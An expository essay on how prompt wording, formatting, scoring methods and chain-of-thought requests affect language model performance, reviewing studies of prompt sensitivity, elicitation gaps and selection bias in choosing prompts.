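# How far prompting skill and the user determine what a language model can do

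## Capability, performance and what a prompt can do

A language model is a computer program that continues text. When someone types a question or an instruction, the program returns an answer whose quality depends partly on what the person typed. Rewording the question, pasting in a document or asking for the working sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. People have drawn conclusions from this that range from the modest (writing clearly helps) to the extravagant (the model has powers that only certain users can bring out). To judge between them, we need to know roughly what happens between the question and the answer, and to use a few ordinary words more strictly than usual. *Prompt* here means all the text that a model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples, documents and the earlier turns of the conversation as well as the question.

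### From prompt to answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has a fixed vocabulary of them. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, put the vocabulary of the Llama models at 30,000 tokens and that of the Falcon models at about 65,000. Given the whole prompt, the neural network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

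P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the "temperature", which whoever runs the model can set. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

An invented example shows what a change of phrase does. Suppose the vocabulary had only three words in it, and the temperature were 1.

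| Text so far | golden | ready | burnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| After forty minutes she opened the oven, and the bread was | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| After three hours she opened the oven, and the bread was | 7% | 3% | 90% |

The network gave the three words scores of 3, 2 and 0.5 in the upper row and 1, 0 and 3.5 in the lower row. The scores differ only because the text changed. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it turns text into scores, are the same in both rows.

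The upper row also shows why a single answer is weak evidence. About one time in eighteen, the model will write that the bread is "burnt" after forty minutes, and since that word then becomes part of the text, the rest of the story will be about burnt bread. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "golden" to 88%, and at zero the software always picks the most probable word. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that the randomness is computed from a starting number, the seed, so fixing the seed, the prompt, the model and the arithmetic fixes the entire answer. Most people who use a chat product never see the seed, and they get a new random draw each time.

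Adding a few tokens to a prompt can greatly change the probabilities of what comes next. Bhargava and colleagues took 5,000 snippets from Wikipedia and used a search algorithm to look for up to ten tokens that, placed in front of each snippet, would make the real next token the model's most probable one. The search succeeded over 97% of the time on all three models. When they picked the target at random from the model's full ranking of possible next tokens, it still succeeded 46% of the time on one model, Falcon-7b, and some tokens moved from the very bottom of the ranking to the top with four added tokens or fewer. These were small models, and steering one token is much easier than steering a whole answer, so the percentages probably don't apply to anything people use today.

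A *base model* is the network produced by the first and longest stage of training, on a huge collection of text. It continues text, so it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers usually then train it further, which is called *fine-tuning*, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

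### What a wrong answer proves

*Performance* is what a model does on a given task with a given prompt and settings. *Capability* is what it can do with some input or after modest further training, whether or not it usually does it. Linguists have long used this distinction in studying human language. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies it to models, using the example of a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but nobody concludes from them that he has lost the skill.

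Researchers usually measure performance with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Someone still has to decide whether "23, 34" becomes "What is 23 + 34?" or a request for the sum, whether solved examples come before it, and how the software samples the answer. Benchmark scores therefore depend on the prompt and the sampling settings as well as the model, even when only the model is named in the headline.

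A wrong answer has several possible explanations besides inability. Sampling may have produced it by chance. The wording may have led the model to do a different task from the one the user intended. Fine-tuning may have made the model decline requests it could fulfil, which people exploit with "jailbreak" prompts. The task may also have needed several steps when the prompt asked for the result straight away. Failure under many different prompts, repeated many times, is evidence that the model lacks a capability, but not proof.

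A *latent capability* is one that ordinary prompts do not bring out. *Elicitation* is any method of getting a model to show a capability it already has, by prompting, search or light training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, covers methods ranging from carefully written prompts to external tools. It warns that evaluators who skip this work will underestimate what a model can do. Light training counts as elicitation because a model that needs very little fine-tuning to show an ability probably had it already. Harding and Sharadin accept this, although they regard a fine-tuned model as strictly speaking a new one.

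The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's performance with an ordinary prompt and its performance with the best elicitation known. The gap can be large. For example, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecast in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, under low elicitation and 62.2% under high. The figures don't show how much of that 29-point gap better wording alone would close. Much of the work in such tests is on the *harness*, the software around a model that manages its context, tools, memory and retries. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and less on the others, and it treats its measurements as lower bounds. The gap also widens when someone finds a better method, even if the model hasn't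 changed.

### "It could do it with the right prompt"

Blaming the prompt for every failure is an empty explanation, because no result could show it to be wrong.

Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some probability of producing any given answer, yet there is almost nothing we would say it can do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) deals with this by requiring a success probability that stays above zero by a definite margin. The margin matters because a model that succeeds on 40% of attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one right in five tries. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts needs about a thousand tries to reach a 63% chance, and someone still has to pick out the right answer from all those attempts.

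A prompt can also contain the answer. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct but doesn't show whether it can add. Their test counts an output as an attempt at the task only if it changes when the relevant part of the question changes and stays the same when the irrelevant part does. If the user changes 23 to 24, a model that is adding will output 58, while this one should still output 57. Without the instruction, a model that is adding should give the same answer whether the question uses a plus sign or "the sum of". Harding and Sharadin admit that the test is coarse, since nearly every change of wording is relevant in translation, but it catches the crude cases.

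The search algorithm in Bhargava and colleagues' experiment found prompts that made the right next token the model's most likely output, but it was given that token in advance. It could also find prompts for many wrong tokens. A person who needs the answer to find the prompt hasn't got the answer from the model.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove the extreme case in *Ask, and it shall be given*. They show that a single transformer (the type of network behind most language models), of finite size and with fixed weights, can compute anything a computer program can, given a suitable prompt. The prompt is itself a program. It encodes a list of simple instructions, such as "move one cell left" or "write a 1", and the transformer carries them out, writing down each step so that it can recover its place. Qiu and colleagues present the result as a theoretical foundation for prompt engineering,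 but it seems to me to show a problem with describing a model as "capable with the right prompt". Their transformer is a special construction with exact arithmetic, and by itself it can only follow instructions of one particular kind. Whoever wrote the program supplied everything else. If the description is true of this transformer for every computable task, then it doesn't distinguish any task from any other.

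The remedy is to specify which prompts are allowed. Sunehag defines a system's capability as the set of targets it can reach within stated limits on computation and input. For a benchmark, sensible rules might be that the same prompt template is used for every question, that its author finalizes it before seeing the test questions, and that it contains no facts about any particular question. Under rules like these, an experiment can refute the claim that a model could do a task with the right prompt.

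### Three ways to a better score

A prompt can supply information, such as a pasted contract, sales figures or a hint. For example, a user might tell the model which function in a faulty program contains the bug, without supplying the repair. Sunehag, who gives this example, calls such a change of input *assistance*, as opposed to capability. *STaD* (2026) measured the effect of assistance by giving models intermediate steps of the solution. Scores rose on all three of its benchmarks. They rose less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the models already scored 78% to 94% unaided, than on two harder sets where they had started between 18% and 46%. The scoring was generous, since a problem counted as solved if any one of the assisted versions came out right. *STaD* states that the gains do not reflect improved capability. They show which step the model had been failing at.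 The gains are still just as useful to someone who only wants the job done.

A prompt can also select among behaviours the model already has. A base model's training text contains exam answers, forum arguments and jokes, and a question on its own could be the start of any of them. According to Harding and Sharadin, few-shot examples (solved examples placed before the real question) work partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task rather than another. But selecting a different behaviour may not improve the answers. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) kept the model, the input and the sampling fixed and varied only the instructions. In one experiment, models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the prompts directed attention to support, conflict or missing information. These prompts measurably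 shifted the judgements, but a shift towards "contradiction" improves accuracy only when the sentences do contradict each other.

Finally, a prompt can get the model to do more computation. A network does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, so a one-token answer gets only one pass of calculation. If the prompt asks for the working, the model may write a hundred tokens first, each with its own pass, and later passes can use the intermediate results. This intermediate reasoning, written before the final answer, is called *chain of thought*. Theory partly explains why it matters. Qiu and colleagues note that transformers that write no intermediate steps cannot in general determine whether a string of digits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Harding and Sharadin say that chain of thought, unlike few-shot examples, doesn't affect whether the model attempts the task,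 only how likely the attempt is to succeed. A *reasoning model* is trained to produce a chain of thought even when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

A prompt elicits capability only through selection and added computation. Supplying information may produce a better answer, but part of that answer came from the user. Real prompts mix these routes, and a solved example can both show the format and teach the method. How a sentence is classified can also depend on who wrote it. Sunehag observes that if we treat a model and its harness as one system, a hint the harness works out itself is the system's own computation, whereas the identical hint from a person is input.

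### Three claims

People who say that prompting matters may mean any of the following, and each asks more of the evidence than the one before.

1. Prompts change outputs.
2. Skilled prompting reliably improves outputs.
3. A particular kind of user reaches capabilities that others cannot.

Nobody disputes that prompts change outputs, which follows almost directly from how the model computes its probabilities. However, people sometimes treat evidence of a change as evidence of a reliable improvement. Two screenshots, one of a poor answer and one of a good answer after a new phrase was added, don't show that the phrase helped, because two answers to the same prompt can differ as much. A prompt reliably improves answers if they score higher on average than answers to the prompt an ordinary person would have written, over repeated draws on many questions that the prompt's author didn't use to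 tune it.

A language model receives only tokens, which is a difficulty for the claim about a particular kind of user. If two people send the same text to the same model with the same settings, the output probabilities are the same, whatever either of them feels about the model. A history of friendly conversation can make a difference only if the harness puts that history into the prompt. A user's attitude to a model, or relationship with it, can therefore affect the results only through what it leads the user to write, attach or ask next, though it might do so. Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model can do this" from "this person can do this using the model", and the second can vary a good deal between people while the first stays the same. To support the claim, an experiment would have to find a *user effect*, a difference in results caused by who uses the model when the model and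 task are held fixed. It would also have to show that the successful users weren't simply supplying information the others lacked, and that a stranger who pasted in their exact words would not get the same results.

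## Changes of wording and format that add no information

Replacing a colon with a dash, or "excludes" with "lacks", tells the model nothing new, so any improvement in the answer must come from the model. Rewording is therefore a fairly clean test of whether skill with words can bring out capability. Researchers have run this test on a large scale, and the early results look alarming.

*Prompt sensitivity* is how much performance changes when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. The usual measure is the *spread*, the best accuracy minus the worst over a set of equivalent prompts p_1 to p_n:

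spread = max_i accuracy(p_i) − min_i accuracy(p_i)

If a model answers 62% of the questions correctly with one version of a prompt, 58% with another and 49% with a third, the spread is 13 percentage points. The spread depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts, and it can't shrink as researchers try more versions. Many researchers therefore also report the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical prompt's score lies from the average.

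### Colons, synonyms and question marks

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts. Their method, FormatSpread, generates formats by varying the separator after a label such as "Passage", the label's capitalization, the spacing and the numbering of the options. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the few-shot examples the same throughout. Testing every format on every question would have taken a lot of computation, so the algorithm runs half its tests on the formats that look best so far and half on those that look worst.

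The median spread was 7.5 points. The spread exceeded 70 points on several tasks and reached a maximum of 76 with LLaMA-2-13B. It persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Later papers tend to quote the 76-point figure, but the median is a better guide to the spread on an ordinary task.

Formatting could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different format. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so good formatting may be hard to learn as a general skill.

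Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested the effect of rewording instructions. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and discarded the faulty paraphrases by hand, leaving roughly 200 per task. With some further tasks and human paraphrases, the study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million individual questions. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

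Their main concern was rankings. They treated each paraphrase as a judge that ranks the models, and measured the agreement between judges with Kendall's W:

W = 12 Σ_i (R_i − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of paraphrases, n the number of models, R_i the sum of the ranks that model i receives, and R̄ the average of those sums. W is 1 if every paraphrase produces the same ranking, and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that doesn't contain a given letter, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On fifteen harder reasoning tasks, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. Even on one of these reasoning tasks, T0pp ranked first of eleven models under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

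Some of this is noise, because Mizrahi and colleagues tested each paraphrase on only 100 questions. A score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. If 200 paraphrases were equally good and their errors independent, the best and worst would still score about 27 points apart. Two hundred paraphrases also make nearly 20,000 pairs, so it isn't surprising that some pair gives very different rankings. But the paraphrases differed significantly on 21 of the 25 tasks, so noise can't explain all of the variation.

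A single character can have a large effect too. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator between few-shot examples and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, scores varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Su and colleagues could rank any of these three models first by choosing the character. A Llama model almost nine times larger than Llama-3.1-8B was no less sensitive to the choice.

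GPT-4o had the largest spread, 45.6 points, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". Its average over the 30 characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Most separators therefore made much less difference than the spread suggests, and a new line, which most people would use anyway, was among the best choices for the open models. Telling the model which separator to expect also helped, raising Qwen's score by 14.2 points.

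### Rewrites that change more than the words

Some studies of "equivalent" prompts use rewrites that aren't equivalent. The largest recent one is Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, for a total of 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus answered them all, and Grok-4-fast scored each answer from 1 to 100. The variants included straightforward paraphrases and changes of style, but also versions with typing errors, versions padded with irrelevant history or fiction, and versions made deliberately vague with words like "roughly". Making an instruction vaguer changes its meaning, so a worse answer to it isn't evidence of sensitivity to wording.

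Xie and colleagues report that instructions with higher average scores also had steadier scores. The fitted line is

mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

and it accounts for 70% of the differences in the mean. They call this a scaling law, which seems too grand. On a scale that stops at 100, one bad answer lowers the average and raises the standard deviation at the same time. Ten scores of 95 and one of 40 have a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of about 16, while eleven scores of 95 have a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of zero. Some relationship of this kind would appear whatever the wording did.

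They also found that technical terms and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast", were unusually common in the prompts with high and steady scores. A program that rewrote prompts to include more of both reduced the variation in scores on code generation by 40.7%. The gain comes at least partly from a clearer request, since turning "fix the code" into a request to debug it against syntax standards tells the model something about what the user wants.

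The evidence is weak in healthcare, where the answer would be most useful. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reworded questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and found that models usually coped with synonyms but often failed when the sentences were rearranged. In one example, about a smoker with a chronic cough, the original wording led to the correct diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but a reordered version led to a wrong diagnosis of pulmonary edema. The general-purpose models tested, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are old, and BioBERT, one of the medical models, is older. The procedure for finding synonyms also suggested replacing "auscultation", the act of listening to the chest, with "stethoscope", the instrument. Earlier medical work that Alkaeed reviews found milder effects, with GPT-4's score falling by about 2.8% when researchers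 changed the order of the answer options.

### How much of it the scoring creates

Researchers need software to score millions of answers, and the software can misjudge them. One common method looks for an exact string, so it accepts "B" but rejects "The second option". Another, likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the highest as the model's choice, without reading a written answer. If the wording of the prompt makes the model likely to begin "The correct answer is B", most of the probability goes to "The", and the comparison between the letters depends on the small remainder.

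Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring explains much of the sensitivity to prompts that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, and scored the answers first by the usual rigid methods and then with a second language model, which saw the correct answer and judged whether the response meant the same thing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. Random guessing earns 25% on questions with four options. A model that can answer 90% of the questions correctly wouldn't start guessing because the template changed, so the scoring software must have failed to read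 its answers.

The average correlation between different templates' rankings of the four open models also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. A scorer doesn't have to be a language model to produce stable rankings. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the conventional software already recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings were about as stable with it as with the judge (both 0.96).

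This is a serious objection to the older results. Sclar and colleagues used likelihood scoring for their main figures, and Mizrahi and colleagues required exact string matches on the BIG-bench tasks, which were most of their tasks. It is now unclear how much of the 76-point spread came from the model failing and how much came from the scoring. The same doubt applies to the delimiter results, since a drop in accuracy could reflect wrong answers or right answers given in an unexpected form.

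The judge may be sensitive to wording as well. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two models as judges, each with two equivalent sets of instructions. One model preferred the same response under both sets on only eight of ten questions, and the other on only seven. But that test was very small, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking a response against a known answer. Hua and colleagues also had people mark 600 answers per benchmark, and the people's majority verdicts closely matched their judge's.

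For each benchmark, people marked the answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions were either always right or always wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% were. For the other 48%, an equivalent prompt changed whether the answer was correct, and random sampling can't explain this because the model always picked the most probable token. Rankings of the four open models on GPQA also stayed unstable with the judge, with a correlation of only 0.50. So wording does affect individual answers, especially near the limit of what a model knows, even though the overall score hardly moves.

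### Newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test that includes recent commercial models. It changes standard benchmark questions in ways that should not affect the correct answer. Human and automated checks confirmed that nearly all of the altered questions still contained everything needed to answer them. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

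| Model | Typos, spacing and other damage to words | Extra symbols or blank lines around the prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing, the change most like a skilled user choosing better words, made almost no difference to four of these five models. The exception was GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with nearly all of its reasoning switched off. They point out that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have tidied the questions into language that is easy for models to process. Typing errors did more harm than paraphrasing, but correcting them takes little skill.

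The same study concludes that prompt changes account for up to half of the variance in a model's results, which sounds hard to square with losses of half a point. The two fit together once one looks at the calculation. Mark each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The variance of all these marks divides into two parts:

V = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance that comes from some questions being harder than others whatever the wording, and V_prompt is the variance that comes from a model getting the same question right under one wording and wrong under another. For example, a model might be asked four questions, each worded in ten ways. If it always gets two right and two wrong, its accuracy is 50% and all the variance is V_item. If it gets every question right in five of the ten wordings, its accuracy is still 50%, but all the variance is V_prompt. In the second case, each wording could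 still score exactly 50%, with two questions right each time, so a large V_prompt doesn't imply that any wording is better overall than another. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their V_prompt includes any randomness in the model, and they treat it as an upper bound.

Letting a model reason first hasn't reliably fixed the problem. With Claude Opus 4.5, a chain of thought reduced the average loss from damaged words only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on samples of 100 questions containing typos. The reasoning version lost 14.7 points on average, the most of any frontier system in the comparison, although it was about as accurate as the standard version on clean text. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models scored recorded attempts at a task against paraphrased instructions. Reasoning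 made GPT-5.1's scores more consistent but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent.

Researchers have only partly tested the models that were at the frontier less than a year ago. The newest models in the broad paraphrase test are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which none of these experiments includes.

### Why the same meaning can give a different answer

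It would be natural to expect a network to convert two equivalent prompts into the same internal state and then carry on identically. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked at whether this happens. Each layer of a network turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Let h_0 and h_1 be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts, Δh the difference between them, and π(y | h) the probability that the model gives to the correct next token y. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, gives

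log π(y | h_1) − log π(y | h_0) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h_0) · Δh

The gradient, ∇ log π, is the rate at which the log probability changes as the hidden state changes. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then limits the difference:

|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h_0)‖ × ‖Δh‖

The gap between the two log probabilities can't exceed the size of the gradient times the distance between the hidden states. A gap of 0.69 means that one probability is twice the other, which is enough to change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

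Liu and Chu compared this with an image classifier, which gradually brings pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, the hidden states of equivalent prompts began almost identical and ended about 70 units apart. The gradient shrank from layer to layer, but not by enough to stop the limit from rising. In the models they tested, the raw scores for the next token also changed more with the template than with the question inside it.

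The account is an incomplete explanation, because a high limit allows a large difference without requiring one. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only when the hidden states are close together, and Liu and Chu found that they aren't. When the researchers made the hidden states identical at a chosen layer, the sensitivity fell, as expected if the later layers start from the same numbers. They tested only small models, with at most four billion weights. Their results still show that these networks retain information about a prompt's wording as well as its meaning.

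Training can make a model less sensitive to phrasing. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, trained four models on several phrasings of each task. During training, each phrasing pushes every weight slightly up or down. For 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions, and ordinary averaging lost about a fifth of the total push. Sadrieh adapted a method that drops the smallest pushes, finds the majority direction for each weight, and averages only the pushes in that direction. In models where training could change all the weights, this nearly halved the variation between phrasings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training on many phrasings raised accuracy more but didn't reliably reduce the variation. If developers adopt methods like this, finding the right phrase will matter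 less.

### "Please" and "I order you"

The Wharton School experiment in *Prompting Science Report 1* shows most clearly that wording can matter a great deal for one question but hardly at all across two hundred. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times with each prompt. Even at temperature zero, the answers to an identical prompt sometimes differed.

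Meincke and colleagues collected 100 answers per question and used three thresholds for passing: all 100 correct, at least 90 correct, or at least 51 correct. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o passed roughly 30%, 36% and 47% of the questions at these thresholds. The choice of threshold changed the result more than most of the prompt changes did.

The standard prompt included an instruction on how to format the answer. Removing it lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 12.1 points at the strictest threshold, but made no detectable difference at the 51% threshold. The instruction seems to have made answers more consistent without increasing the number of questions the models got right in a majority of attempts. Some of the benefit may also have come from making the answers easier for the scoring software to read.

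They then compared two openings, "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". This is a narrow test of politeness, and other researchers have tried many more tones. "Please" raised GPT-4o's success rate by 61 points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. These are the extremes of 198 comparisons, but the big differences are real, because with 100 tries on each side, chance alone would usually produce a largest gap of no more than about 20 points.

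Over the whole benchmark, the differences between ordering a model and asking it politely mostly disappeared. At the strictest threshold, the measured difference for GPT-4o was zero. At the 51% threshold, GPT-4o did 4 points better when ordered, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini did 6.6 points better at that threshold when asked politely, the only statistically significant result among the six comparisons of the two openings.

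The arithmetic of cancelling is simple. Let d_q be the change in the success rate on question q when "please" replaces "I order you". The change over a benchmark of N questions is the average:

D = (1/N) Σ_q d_q

Suppose that every question shifts by 20 points, up or down with equal chance. Over 198 questions, the average shift will typically be only 20/√198, or about 1.4 points, in either direction. The individual shifts mostly offset each other because politeness doesn't favor correct answers over wrong ones. It nudges the probabilities, and on questions where the model is undecided, the nudge may go either way.

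A change of wording can help or hurt on all questions, or its effect can depend on the question. Sadrieh found that, on average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, and on two of the tasks it was more than 70%. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for all examples. Prompting skill can exploit a general effect, because a user can learn which phrase works. To exploit an effect that depends on the question, the user would need to know which phrase suits that question before seeing the answer, and nothing about the word "please" indicates which questions it suits.

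### The best of ten prompts

People often choose a prompt by trying several and keeping the one that performs best. This produces an apparent improvement even if all the prompts are equally good.

Take ten prompts, and suppose that with each of them the model answers any question correctly with probability 0.5, independently of everything else. A developer tests each prompt on 200 questions. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which luck moves a score, is

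√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The ten scores might be 49%, 52.5%, 46.5%, 50.5%, 55.5%, 48%, 51%, 44.5%, 53% and 49.5%. The developer picks the fifth prompt and reports that careful wording has raised accuracy to 55.5%. On average, the highest of ten such scores is 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 5.4 points (1.54 × 3.5). This overestimate is called *selection bias*, and it grows with more prompts or fewer questions. The table shows how many points luck adds to the best score, on average, under the same assumptions.

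| Equally good prompts tried | 100 questions | 200 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 13.7 | 9.7 | 4.3 |

In practice the bias is usually smaller, because developers test all the prompts on the same questions and the prompts often get the same result. But it can still be large enough to mislead developers. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that someone building a product should compare models by the score each gets with its best instruction. With about 200 paraphrases and 100 questions, as in their study, luck could add as much as 14 points to that score. If someone tries ten phrasings on 20 questions at home, the best one will look about 17 points better than it is. The same bias can affect programs that search for prompts automatically, which can try hundreds.

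The remedy is a *held-out test*. The developer sets aside another 200 questions at the start, chooses the winner using only the first 200, and then runs it once on the questions set aside. The fifth prompt won by luck on the first set, and that luck doesn't carry over to new questions, so its expected score on them is 50%, with a standard error of 3.5 points as before. If its true accuracy were 55%, its expected score would be 55%. The developer should also run the ordinary prompt on the held-out questions, so that neither score in the comparison was used to choose the winner.

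The held-out questions are a fair test only if they play no part in choosing the prompt. A developer who sees a disappointing 49%, tests the runner-up on the same questions and continues until a prompt scores well has turned them into a second selection set. Two hundred questions are also too few to confirm a small gain. If two prompts produce different verdicts on a fifth of the questions, it takes about 900 fresh questions for a true gain of 3 points to be twice its standard error.

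## Step-by-step instructions and worked examples

Asking a model to write out its working, unlike choosing between "please" and an order, greatly raises its average score on some kinds of problem, and the same request works across many questions. It is the clearest case of a prompt bringing out an ability the model already had. Developers have since built much of the benefit into the models, so users have less need to make the request.

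### One problem, answered both ways

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a school problem. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. How many does it have now? The model wrote 27 when it gave only an answer, and the correct answer, 9, when it wrote its working first. The table shows what the network has to calculate to produce the next number at each point.

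| Text after the question | Calculation needed for the next number |
|---|---|
| The answer is | 23 − 20, and then the result + 6 |
| Lunch took 20, which leaves 23 − 20 = | 23 − 20 |
| Lunch took 20, which leaves 23 − 20 = 3. With 6 more, that makes 3 + 6 = | 3 + 6 |

A network has a fixed number of layers, and each pass goes through them once, in order. In the top row, an early layer has to finish the subtraction so that a later layer can use the result. In the bottom row, the 3 is already in the text, so the next pass starts again at the first layer with only the addition left to do. A large network can easily fit two steps into one pass, but it will run out of layers if a problem has enough steps that each depend on the result of the one before.

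*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made this argument precise. One of its examples is repeated squaring, where each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer that answers directly can do only as many serial steps as its depth allows, however long the question is. If it first writes T intermediate tokens, it can in principle compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can. Li and colleagues also trained transformers on repeated squaring and two similar tasks. The networks needed only a few layers when they wrote out the steps, but needed many layers or failed when they didn't.

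What a transformer can compute also depends on how many intermediate steps it writes out. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length adds little power, but a number that grows in proportion to the length adds more. These theorems describe what a network could compute with suitable weights, so experiments are needed to find out whether a particular trained model uses the extra steps.

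### The experiments of 2022

Wei and colleagues put eight solved problems before each question. They compared prompts that gave only the answers to these problems with prompts that also showed the working. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, showing the working raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from about 18% to 57%.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also tested why writing out the working helped. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, as long as the equation it would have needed, it did no better than with the ordinary prompt. So extra passes through the model weren't enough without intermediate results to work on. Writing the working after the answer didn't help either, which fits the explanation that the model builds its answer on the steps it has already written.

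The same examples didn't help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical working. Only models with around 100 billion weights benefited, so the examples can't have supplied the whole ability. The examples didn't need a gifted writer either, since three members of the team independently wrote out working for the same problems and all three versions beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

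The exact words mattered to some extent. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, including these:

| Phrase added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| (none) | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

Picking the best of 16 phrases slightly overstates that phrase's effect, but luck can't explain a gain of 61 points, and "First," did almost as well. The successful phrases all lead the model to start working through the problem.

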